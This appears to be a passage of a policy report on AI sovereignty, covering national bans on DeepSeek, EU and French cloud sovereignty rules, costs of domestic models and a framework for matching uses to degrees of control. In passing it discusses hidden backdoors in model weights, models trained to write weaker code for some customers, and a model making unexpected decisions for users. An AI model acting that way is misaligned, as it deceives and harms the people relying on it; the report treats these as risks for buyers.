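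| Taiwan | In January and February 2025 the government told public agencies not to use DeepSeek, citing data leaks and transfers abroad | Banned | Banned | Unclear; the reasons do not fit an offline copy |
| South Korea | The privacy regulator stopped new downloads from February to April 2025; several ministries blocked access at work | Available again | Blocked at those ministries | Not covered |
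| Italy | In January 2025 the data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing data of people in Italy | Covered, for everyone | Covered, for everyone | Not covered |
| Czech Republic | In July 2025 the government banned DeepSeek's products in public administration | Banned | Banned | Exempt if they run locally without contact with DeepSeek |

Regulators issued the Italian and South Korean orders under privacy law, not government buying rules, because of what DeepSeek did with people's data. An office in Rome that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machine sends the company no data. Chatham House describes a similar dispute in Germany, where DeepSeek faced removal from app stores over data protection.

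A Taiwanese agency would be unwise to rely on the gap in the wording. Government policy already keeps Chinese information technology out of public offices, so an official who installed an offline copy of a Chinese model would have a weak defence.

The Czech exemption comes closest to a carefully reasoned rule. The country's cybersecurity agency had objected to DeepSeek because the company sends data to China and must cooperate with the Chinese state. It accepted that neither objection applies to an open model that an agency can inspect and run locally. But a local copy can contain hidden behaviours that an inspection would miss.

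### China's limits on foreign models

China excludes foreign models mainly by controlling which AI services may be offered to the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The internet regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to build public services only on base models registered with the authorities, which in practice ruled out foreign open-weight models such as Llama.

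The measures exempt companies and research bodies that do not offer the service to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore experiment with Llama on its own machines, but a Chinese start-up can't put it in a consumer app. Beijing is mainly concerned with what the public can read, whereas American rules are strictest for the government's own use and leave the public free to choose. American providers also impose their own restrictions. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and Anthropic refuses companies under Chinese control.

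### The European Commission's scoring framework

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework treats everything outside the European Union as foreign and does not name individual countries. The Commission published it in October 2025 for its own purchase of cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years. It is a tender document and binds nobody else, although other public buyers can copy it.

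Evaluators look at eight objectives and give the bid one of five assurance levels on each:

- **Level 0:** Companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- **Level 1:** EU law formally applies, but companies outside the EU still have exclusive control, so enforcement is limited.
- **Level 2:** EU law applies and courts can enforce it, but the service still depends on foreign companies in important ways.
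- **Level 3:** European companies have substantial influence, and foreign control is marginal.
- **Level 4:** Control is entirely European, with no critical dependence on anyone outside.

The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective before the tender opens. A bid that falls short on even one of them is out. The evaluators then give each remaining bid a sovereignty score, which counts towards the award along with the other criteria:

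Score = the sum over all eight objectives of weight × (points won ÷ points available)

Suppose a Belgian company bids to run a licensed American model in Brussels. Its own staff would operate the service on American chips and cloud software. The weights below are the Commission's, but the shares of points are invented.

| Objective | What the evaluators examine | Weight | Share of points won | Contribution |
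|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Who owns, finances and directs the provider | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Legal | Which foreign laws and courts can reach it | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Data and AI | Who controls the data and the AI models | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Operational | Whether Europeans can run it without the foreign supplier | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Supply chain | Where the hardware and software come from | 20 | 30% | 6 |
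| Technology | Open standards, and the right to inspect and change the software | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Security and compliance | Certification, audits and who handles incidents | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Environment | Energy use and efficiency | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **57** |

The tender requires level 2 throughout. The Belgian company buys all its equipment, software and support from one American supplier, so the evaluators give it level 1 on supply chain and reject the bid despite its score of 57. For the next tender, the company hires a second European company to maintain the software and keeps a stock of spare chips. That raises its supply chain level to 2 and its supply chain score to 40% of the points, and the bid passes with a score of 59.

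The minimum levels address the weakness in the formula Singh and Sengupta proposed for countries, which lets a high mark in one area offset a low mark in another. A bid with no points on law and full marks on everything else would score 90 here. Without minimum levels, it would beat nearly every realistic competitor, even though a foreign court could reach all the data.

The weights given to the objectives are debatable. Supply chain counts for twice as much as law, but a tax office mainly worried about a foreign government reading its files would probably want the opposite. The office could set a high minimum for the legal objective, which matters more than the weight because bidders who fall below it are eliminated.

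In April 2026 the Commission chose four European groups for the contracts. One of them includes S3NS, the Thales company that runs on Google's technology. The framework therefore allowed American technology when a European company controlled the service, though a strict origin rule would have excluded it.

### French certification and the planned EU law

France has had similar rules for longer. SecNumCloud is a pass-or-fail security qualification for cloud services from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Since 2022 the requirements have included protection from foreign law. The operator must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each or 39% together. The operator must also keep customers' data in the EU and be able to run the service day to day without depending on an outside supplier.

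A 2024 law requires French state bodies that put particularly sensitive data on a commercial cloud to protect it from access by foreign authorities. They usually do this by using a SecNumCloud service. S3NS, which uses Google's technology, qualified in December 2025, so ANSSI, like the Commission, accepts American technology under French control. The qualification gives strong protection against a foreign order to disclose data, because the company that holds the data is French. It gives weaker protection against an order that Google stop supplying S3NS, which would keep running but would need Google's updates in the long run.

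SecNumCloud covers cloud services but not the models that customers run on them. ANSSI checks who runs the servers, who can log in and where the data goes, but not how the models were trained.

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act would set common rules for how public bodies across the Union buy sovereign cloud services. It is not in force. Parliament and the member states have to agree on it first, which normally takes well over a year from the Commission's proposal, and they disagree about how far to exclude American companies. Until the Act takes effect, a public buyer in Poland or Portugal has to write its own criteria or borrow the Commission's.

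### A Chinese model on domestic servers

A government department might download a Qwen model from Alibaba and have its own staff run it on servers in its own country. How government buying rules apply to this depends almost entirely on where the department is.

An American civilian agency could use Alibaba's Qwen models under M-25-22, which favours American AI but does not forbid foreign models. The Pentagon could also use them today unless the Secretary has excluded them, because section 1532 bans only DeepSeek by name. Section 1651 would forbid the department from using Qwen, including versions it had fine-tuned. The Australian, Taiwanese, Italian, South Korean and Czech measures all target DeepSeek and do not mention Qwen.

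Under the Commission's framework, the Chinese model might score higher than the American one. If the Belgian company replaced its licensed American model with Qwen and changed nothing else, it would hold the weights, could modify them and would not need the developer's permission to keep using the model. Its share of points might rise from 60% to 80% on operations, from 40% to 70% on technology and from 50% to 60% on data and AI, which would raise its total score from 59 to 67.5. A strict evaluator might reduce the supply chain score from 40% to 30% because the weights came from Hangzhou, but that would lower the total by only two points.

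That result is reasonable for a buyer who fears an order like the one in June 2026, but much less reassuring for one who fears sabotage, because none of the eight objectives requires checking for backdoors. The framework also treats China and the United States alike, so a government that regards one as an adversary and the other as an ally will want to add its own criterion.

Some rules in American law are based on testing. Section 6603 of the 2026 act calls for testing standards and benchmarks for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified systems, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the same act requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. Such rules depend on how a particular model behaves on a particular system, so they could apply to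 Qwen and Claude alike. Their effectiveness is limited by the tests, which remain poor at finding a well-hidden trigger.

### Should local hosting be exempt?

In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, wrote to Washington asking it not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. It argued that rules meant for services run by foreign companies should not apply to public weights on a user's own servers. A start-up that has downloaded the weights sends the provider no data, and the provider cannot change or withdraw the start-up's copy.

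According to *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Tang, 2026), the association also argued that Chinese models are far cheaper than closed American ones, and that limiting them would strengthen the largest American companies and give those companies less reason to lower their prices. Tang was writing in the newspaper of China's science ministry, which has an interest in promoting this argument. The start-ups have an interest too, since many of them build on Chinese models.

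Larger companies made a related case. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed a letter of 24 July in favour of open weights. The letter also asked lawmakers not to treat distillation in general as theft, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that organisations running open weights on their own machines are good customers for Nvidia because, unlike Google and Amazon, they don't design their own chips.

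The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China argued the opposite in November. They found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and that the risk grows as the models become more capable. Local hosting does not address this risk, because a model trained to write weaker code for certain customers will do so on a server in Virginia just as it would on one in Hangzhou. CrowdStrike found DeepSeek's flawed code by running the downloaded weights itself.

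The association is right about data and cut-off, because whoever controls the server controls the data and access to the model. The other side is right about backdoors and values, which come with the weights wherever the model is hosted. Exempting locally hosted models from every requirement is therefore too generous, but ignoring local hosting would give up a real benefit. The Czech exemption could be a good starting point if the government added conditions, such as blocking the model's outside connections and having a program or a person check any code it writes before use.

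A flat ban still makes sense for some buyers. A defence ministry that writes software for weapons has a determined adversary, and one hidden flaw could be disastrous. A ban is also simple to explain to thousands of contractors, whereas conditions require staff who can check them. But a ban protects only against the developers it names. Poisoned web pages can plant a backdoor in an American or a domestic model, so the ministry would also need to isolate that model and check the code it writes.

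A government can choose its own suppliers and write conditions into their contracts without forbidding anyone else to download anything. Some opponents of a ban say it would be pointless because nobody can stop people downloading public files, which is a good objection to a ban on the general public but carries much less weight against a buying rule. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026) carries a CNBC report in which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this objection and adds that a ban might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

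### What the rules cover and whether they work

The table gives each rule's status in early December 2026 and the risks it addresses. "Listed companies" means that the rule removes a risk only when that risk comes from developers the rule names.

| Rule | Status | Cut-off | Data | Updates | Backdoors | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-22 | In force | Partly, through the right to move to another supplier | Partly | Partly | Ignored | Ignored; M-26-04 covers political neutrality |
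| Section 1532 (2026 act) | In force | Listed companies | Listed companies | Listed companies | Listed companies | Listed companies |
| Section 1651 (2027 bill) | Proposed | Listed companies | Listed companies | Listed companies | Listed companies and derivatives | Listed companies and derivatives |
| Section 1652, bill of materials (2027 bill) | Proposed | Ignored | Ignored | Partly, by recording versions | Partly, by recording ancestry | Ignored |
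| Italian and South Korean privacy orders | Italy's has no end date; South Korea's pause is over | Ignored | DeepSeek's app and service | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Ignored | Partly | Ignored | Ignored | Yes, as the state defines them |
| EU Cloud Sovereignty Framework | In use for the Commission's own contracts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ignored | Ignored |
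| SecNumCloud | In force | Partly | Yes | Partly | Ignored | Ignored |

Section 1650 of the American defence bill also has an unusual provision on values. It would require every company that supplies AI to the Pentagon to cite sources in the AI's output and flag any that a foreign adversary controls, though suppliers could still train on any data they liked. This is more precise than a ban, since a reader could see that a paragraph about Taiwan relied on Chinese state media. However, a language model often can't identify which of its training texts a sentence is based on, so the rule would work best for models that look up documents before they answer.

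Hardly anyone has measured whether these rules work. South Korea has the clearest result, though a narrow one. Its regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, the company changed its practices, and the app returned after about ten weeks. A privacy order can therefore change how a company handles data, but nobody would expect it to reveal anything about backdoors.

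The bans based on a model's origin are much harder to assess. Evidence of whether section 1532 works would include how many DeepSeek installations the Pentagon found and removed, how many waivers the Secretary granted, and whether contractors switched to other Chinese models. The department does not appear to have published any of this. The House committees found that the use of Chinese models across the American economy is hard to track, so breaches of a wider ban would also be hard to detect.

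Supporters of early bans often cite Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House committees recount that Congress's intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The episode is good evidence that a late ban costs more than an early one, but weaker evidence of how much spying or sabotage the removal prevented. An AI model is also easier to replace than network equipment if the software around it does not depend on one developer.

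The European rules are largely untested. The Commission's first contracts under its framework date from April 2026, and no foreign government has yet tried to cut off or search one of the services it chose. A buyer could test a service by disconnecting the foreign supplier for a week to see whether it keeps running. This would be better evidence than a score based largely on the bidder's own documents.

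## What domestic control costs in money and capability

A government that disconnects its foreign supplier for a week needs another model ready to take over. It might spend about a million dollars a year or several billion, depending on how much control it wants over that model. The replacement will usually be weaker than the best model the government could rent.

### The price of each step

The options in the table range from operating someone else's model to training a frontier one. Except in the last row, computing costs are based on $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by the costs that Lu and colleagues list for the open models DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1. The table excludes staff, data and failed experiments. The electricity figures for Kimi K3, SEA-LION and A.X K1 are estimates based on what comparable chips use.

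| Step | Example | Chips and time | Electricity | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run open weights locally | One installation of Kimi K3 | At least 64 chips, all year | About 100 kilowatts, continuously | About $1.1 million a year |
| Fine-tune an open model | SEA-LION, 70 billion weights | 128 chips for three weeks and 64 for eight days | About 0.04 GWh | About $150,000 |
| Train a mid-sized model | Apertus, 70 billion weights | 4,096 chips for about 90 days | About 5 GWh | $12 million to $18 million |
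| Train a larger model | South Korea's A.X K1, 519 billion weights | 1,024 to 1,536 chips for 73 days | 1 to 1.5 GWh | $3.6 million to $5.4 million |
| Train a frontier model | A typical 2026 cluster | 100,000 chips or more | 130 to 180 megawatts, continuously | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model, plus $3 billion to $5 billion for the cluster |

The Kimi K3 figure is a minimum. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more linked chips, and the newest chips probably cost more than $2 an hour. A backup site for emergencies doubles the bill, and one installation cannot serve a whole civil service. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week also takes at least five people.

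Many offices could manage with a much smaller system. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models within a year or less. A small agency that can accept last year's capabilities may need only a good workstation.

Fine-tuning takes little computing power. A smaller SEA-LION model, with 9 billion weights, took eight chips about a week, or less than $3,000 at the same rate. But Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a fine-tuned national model in the single-digit millions of dollars. Most of the difference presumably pays for people and data. For the 70-billion-weight version, the Singaporean team used 4.5 million pairs of instructions and answers in Southeast Asian languages. It also had to write tests for Lao and Khmer because there were no good ones.

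Headline figures understate the computing time needed to train a model from scratch. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, gives about 6 million chip-hours for the main run but notes that this excludes failures and downtime. Its more realistic estimate of 90 days on 4,096 chips comes to nearly 9 million. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) puts the total above 10 million. Interruptions are routine at this scale. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

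The Swiss project also gives an idea of the staff required. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the October 2026 update, lists three leads, a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors, though many of these were probably part-time. The team continued training the previous version's weights, which took about 2 million chip-hours and 1.1 GWh, while the whole project had an allocation of about 9 million chip-hours. A finance ministry should therefore budget for several times the cost of the final run.

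The number of weights in a national model is a poor guide to what it cost. A.X K1, from a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, has seven times as many weights as Apertus but took less than half the computing. It uses only 33 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, while Apertus uses all 70 billion. It was also trained on about 10 trillion fragments, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus. Together, these two differences cut the arithmetic by roughly two-thirds.

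Training a frontier model costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single model to cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and they cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, a country that spent $1 billion to match the leaders this year would need $3.5 billion next year and $12 billion the year after. Some clusters are also now larger than the 100,000-chip cluster in the table. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 550,000 chips.

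The cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls just as quickly. Better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months, so the same ability takes an eighth as much after two years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's.

### How far a domestic copy trails the frontier

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, then the newest option for a government that wanted its own copy of a strong model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

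ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

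The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

Several caveats apply:

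- The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse more, so the gap in practice is smaller for them.
- Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only a selection of their tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone.
- The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in.
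- One success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Estimates of the lag vary with the kind of work. In May, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for open-weight models, similar in size to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A later general comparison by CAISI implies a lag of six months. It found GLM-5.2, from June, about level overall with GPT-5.2, from the previous December. Epoch AI's later studies of particular skills found lags of about seven months for visual reasoning (September) and six to seven months for hacking (October).

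In the summer, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of the summer range, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, although the two organizations used different tests.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data. A buyer will probably notice a larger gap in its own work than the published scores suggest.

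Models that countries train from scratch are much further behind. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says they all trail the frontier by a long way but doesn't give a figure in months. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Training Apertus, one of these models, took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. The American export controls that briefly covered the most advanced closed models in 2025 started at 10²⁶, about 15 times as many.

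### Where a weaker model is good enough

Summarising a report or translating a letter has a fairly fixed standard, so a model that meets it remains good enough even when better models exist elsewhere. The same is true of searching an archive, where the model mostly has to restate the passages it is given.

Older test results show that the gap can vary widely by task. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST published in December 2025, the model answered 89.3% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, against 89.8% for GPT-5. On a set of hacking challenges, it solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. A buyer who chose Kimi over GPT-5 as a reference assistant would have given up almost no accuracy, but a security team making the same choice would have given up nearly half of GPT-5's success rate.

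A national model can even be the better choice for a neglected language. Xu and colleagues had bilingual people rate translations without knowing which model had produced them. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the small Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100. A larger European model, EuroLLM 22B, scored 3.5, and a French one, Ministral 3 8B, scored zero. For English into Dutch, however, EuroLLM scored 85 and Apertus 74. The raters were members of the research team and their professional contacts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

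The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result beats Meta's Llama Scout. Upgrades to domestic models also need checking. In automatic tests of translation from English into Serbian in Cyrillic script, the small Apertus model's score fell from 54.9 in version 1.0 to 8.2 in version 1.5.

Coding falls in between. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. An office maintaining ordinary software may therefore lose little capability by using one of them, especially if it tests the code anyway.

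Cyber defence is different because the capability it requires keeps rising. A defender has to keep up with attackers, who may have access to a frontier model through a jailbreak or an account in a false name. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best one 18 months earlier, at about £65 per attempt. If progress was steady, the number of steps grew about 1.8 times every six months, so a defender with a six-month-old model would be looking for flaws with a tool that can complete only a little over half as many steps as the newest one.

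Open models are also highly useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the shrinking lag between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

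Still, much defensive work does not need a frontier model. A trailing model can sort through logs, decide which patches to install first and review code, and a model that does the task can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses, as Hugging Face found in July. Woodward and Rogoyski call trailing capability "a floor, not parity". A security agency should keep its own copy of a trailing model as that floor and continue to seek access to the best closed models.

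### What national programmes have built and still import

Many governments have started to pay for domestic capacity. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index first published in April 2026 and updated in August, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, though 40% of those countries have only one. About 59% of the projects concern infrastructure such as data centres, 32% models and 9% data. By June, 21 models had been trained from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

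Investment is far more concentrated than projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. These totals overstate what exists because they mix announced plans with money already spent. CNAS finds programmes operating across computing, models and data in only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan.

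Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold within a year of a January 2025 government plan, and British firms are building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. But a single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

Most programmes still rely on foreign suppliers, above all American ones:

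- **Chips.** Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. CNAS can hardly imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near future.
- **Partners.** More than three-fifths of projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April.
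- **Base models.** Of the 25 model projects that disclose which open model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

Meinhardt and colleagues found that Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries by June 2026. Nvidia says some can be running within 90 days. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. Local developers in some countries have gained access to powerful chips for the first time. But moving to another chipmaker later would mean rewriting a lot of code, and the buyer still depends on American export policy. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia's chips.

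Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often rearrange dependence without removing it. That is fair, but the new arrangement can still be safer. A hosted model stops working when its provider switches it off, whereas chips already in a national data centre keep running after an export ban. The country loses access to spare parts and the next generation of chips, but the harm builds over years. Renting a national data centre's capacity from a foreign partner gives less protection, because the partner can leave. OpenAI alone decided to shelve its Stargate UK project.

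### Domestic models as a diversion or as insurance

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that most countries will fall behind because they fail to use AI rather than because they fail to build it. On this view, money spent on a national model could have gone to better tools and training for schools, hospitals and tax offices. The paper accepts that health care, national security and similar services need some domestic computing, but says governments often overstate how much.

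A national model may also go unused. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held 88% of the market for models that businesses access through a programming interface. Civil servants who use a stronger model at home may avoid a weaker official one at work. The national model therefore has to keep up with commercial ones, and losing one leading engineer can delay a project by months or longer.

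Christoph proposes a stricter test, in which finance ministries ask which national objective a project serves, how much bargaining power it creates and what else the money could buy. He assigns Apertus to the research budget because Switzerland gives the model away and so has nothing to withhold. He is right about bargaining power, but a fallback that creates none can still be valuable because it keeps a service running after a supplier has gone. Christoph partly allows for this by treating some projects as options, which governments should fund in small stages with a date for renewal or closure.

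The best counterargument is that useful domestic capacity costs far less than frontier capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski describe what a country without frontier models can realistically obtain and give rough, order-of-magnitude estimates of the costs.

| What a country can obtain | What it pays for | Indicative cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over running models | Domestic servers for open-weight or licensed models, serving government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
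| Control over data and rules | National authority over data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| National models | Fine-tuning open-weight models for local languages and priority fields | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Commercial neglect of local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

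None of this requires training a model from scratch, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Song and colleagues want a baseline of domestic computing, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training unrealistic. The remaining dispute is over national models trained from raw data but below the frontier. A downloaded copy of a foreign model protects against a cut-off at lower cost and is usually more capable, so the case for a model like Apertus has to rest on other benefits, such as known training data, support for a neglected language or training a generation of engineers.

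Whether the fallback is worth its cost depends on what would stop without it. Suppose a government spends $20 million a year on servers and staff that can take over its most important AI uses, and expects an 18-day interruption like the one in June once every ten years. The spending pays for itself if each interruption would otherwise cost more than $200 million, or about $11 million a day. A ministry that uses AI to draft letters would not lose that much, but a government whose hospitals, tax collection and benefit payments all relied on one provider might.

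The fallback is weaker than the model it replaces, so it prevents only part of the loss. But unlike ordinary insurance, it can be useful every day, because its servers can handle confidential work. This makes a fallback in regular use a much better investment than one that sits idle until an emergency, and staff will already know how to operate it.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, because political pressure on Chinese models could close the sites that distribute them. They also advise keeping enough chips to run the models and having agencies rehearse the switch regularly. But they warn against letting any of this crowd out basic security. The AI-assisted attacks they reviewed mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by fixing those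 than by training a model.

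## Matching each use to a degree of control

A government that has fixed its default passwords still has to choose a model for each office. Haefner (2026), in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, complains that too many executives choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them. Governments do ask, but often about the whole country rather than each use. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, warns that national plans may depend on a distinction many leave unresolved, between uses that can manage with "good enough" AI and those that need frontier models.

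Capability is only one part of the choice. Six questions about a use cover the rest:

1. How long can it stop?
2. How sensitive is its data?
3. Can people or other software check its outputs before they take effect?
4. What can the system do without approval?
5. How far do its answers depend on values?
6. How much does it need frontier capability?

A government should ask them about a task, because a department or a product usually covers several.

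### Answers that exclude an arrangement

Some answers rule an arrangement out however cheap or capable it is. Others leave it available but add the cost of a safeguard.

| Question | Answer that rules something out | Answer that only adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| How long can it stop? | Not even for the time a switch takes: nothing that anyone abroad can turn off | Hours to weeks: any arrangement, with a fallback that starts in time |
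| How sensitive is its data? | The provider's home government must not read it: no foreign-hosted service, and no licensed deployment that the supplier can still reach | Ordinary personal data: any arrangement that privacy law allows, with names removed where possible |
| Can anyone check its outputs? | Nobody can, and an error would be grave: no model from a provider whose government might want to cause one, wherever the model runs | Checking is slow: any arrangement, plus the staff or software to do it |
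| What can it do without approval? | Irreversible and dangerous things that nobody checks: no language model at all | Reversible things: any arrangement, with limits and logs |
| How far do answers depend on values? | The buyer must be able to change what the model refuses or stresses: no foreign-hosted service, and no licensed deployment with fixed filters | A reader would notice a slant: any arrangement, with comparison tests |
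| Does it need frontier capability? | Last year's ability would fail: in most countries no domestically trained model, and often no open-weight one | A better model would save some time: whichever costs less overall |

**Stopping time** should include the time needed to approve a replacement. A hospital might install another model within a day but need three months to validate it, so the interruption would last three months unless the hospital had validated the fallback beforehand. Even an important service can use a foreign-hosted model day to day if it has a tested local copy ready. An exception is an ambulance dispatcher that cannot tolerate even a minute's interruption, whose main system and backup should both run under domestic control.

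**Sensitive data** is a stricter test because a fallback cannot undo a disclosure to a foreign government. The degree of control needed depends on who might read the data. A ministry's draft position on fishing quotas, for example, is most sensitive if the country it is negotiating with might see it. Requests that are harmless individually can also be revealing together. A foreign government could learn a good deal from a month of a finance ministry's questions about one bank.

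For **checking**, a model's origin matters more than where it runs. Running a foreign model on isolated domestic servers removes the risks of cut-off and data exposure, but not the risk of a backdoor in the weights. Training a model domestically resolves concerns about its origin only if the training data and suppliers are sound.

**Approval** is the easiest answer for a buyer to change. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that leaving the last word mainly to the model's provider fits organisations' practical needs poorly when an AI system's action can change a working system, disclose information or commit an organisation to something. A government can keep the last word by requiring a person to approve such actions. As Woodward and Rogoyski note, Moonshot itself warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and it advises customers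 to set explicit limits.

A model's **values** matter more when a slant in its output is harder to see. Customers of a hosted service can write their own instructions for the model, but only within the provider's limits.

**Frontier capability** is the one need that can count against domestic control. The office can best measure this need by giving 200 of its old cases to the best model it could rent and the best one it could hold, then having staff mark the results without knowing which model produced them. If the marks are about the same, the office doesn't need a frontier model. Singapore's SEA-LION team shrank its fourth version from 70 billion to 27 billion weights because, according to Lu and colleagues, users in the region preferred smaller models that cost less to run.

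With the answers in hand, the procedure is short:

1. Divide the work into tasks that share the same data, outputs and powers.
2. Cross out the arrangements that the answers on data, checking and values exclude.
3. Cross out any that are too weak for the task.
4. From what is left, choose the cheapest, counting the cost of its safeguards and of a fallback.
5. If nothing is left, change the task by removing data or adding an approval step, or leave it to people.

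A foreign-hosted service is usually the best choice when the data is harmless, someone checks the output, and the office can tolerate an interruption or switch to another service. A licensed local deployment suits confidential work that needs a closed model's ability, as long as the supplier cannot access the deployment. A locally run foreign model suits confidential work, uses that require a certified version, and services that must keep running, provided that a slightly older model is capable enough and the office can detect hidden faults. Domestic training is worth its cost for the few uses where the government must know how the model was made, and for languages that no available model handles well.

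The degree of control a use needs can change over time. Lu and colleagues advise governments to set triggers for a review, such as a widening capability gap, a much better open model, a change in a supplier's prices or policies, or new domestic skills. A change in what the system is allowed to do should also trigger a review. An assistant that only drafted payment orders last year may be sending them this year under the same contract.

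### What a fallback is worth

Suppose that a use has a 10% chance each year of an 18-day cut-off, and that every day without the model costs $200,000. These figures are illustrative, apart from the 18 days, which is how long the June 2026 order lasted. The expected loss is

0.10 × 18 × $200,000 = $360,000 a year

A fallback that is ready in one day leaves only that day's loss, or $20,000 a year on average. It is therefore worth up to $340,000 a year. More generally,

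value = p × L × (D − r)

where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, L the loss per day, D the length of the cut-off in days and r the number of days the fallback needs to start. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of the fallback per year |
|---|---|
| None | $340,000 |
| The yearly chance is 2% | $68,000 |
| The cut-off lasts 90 days | $1,780,000 |
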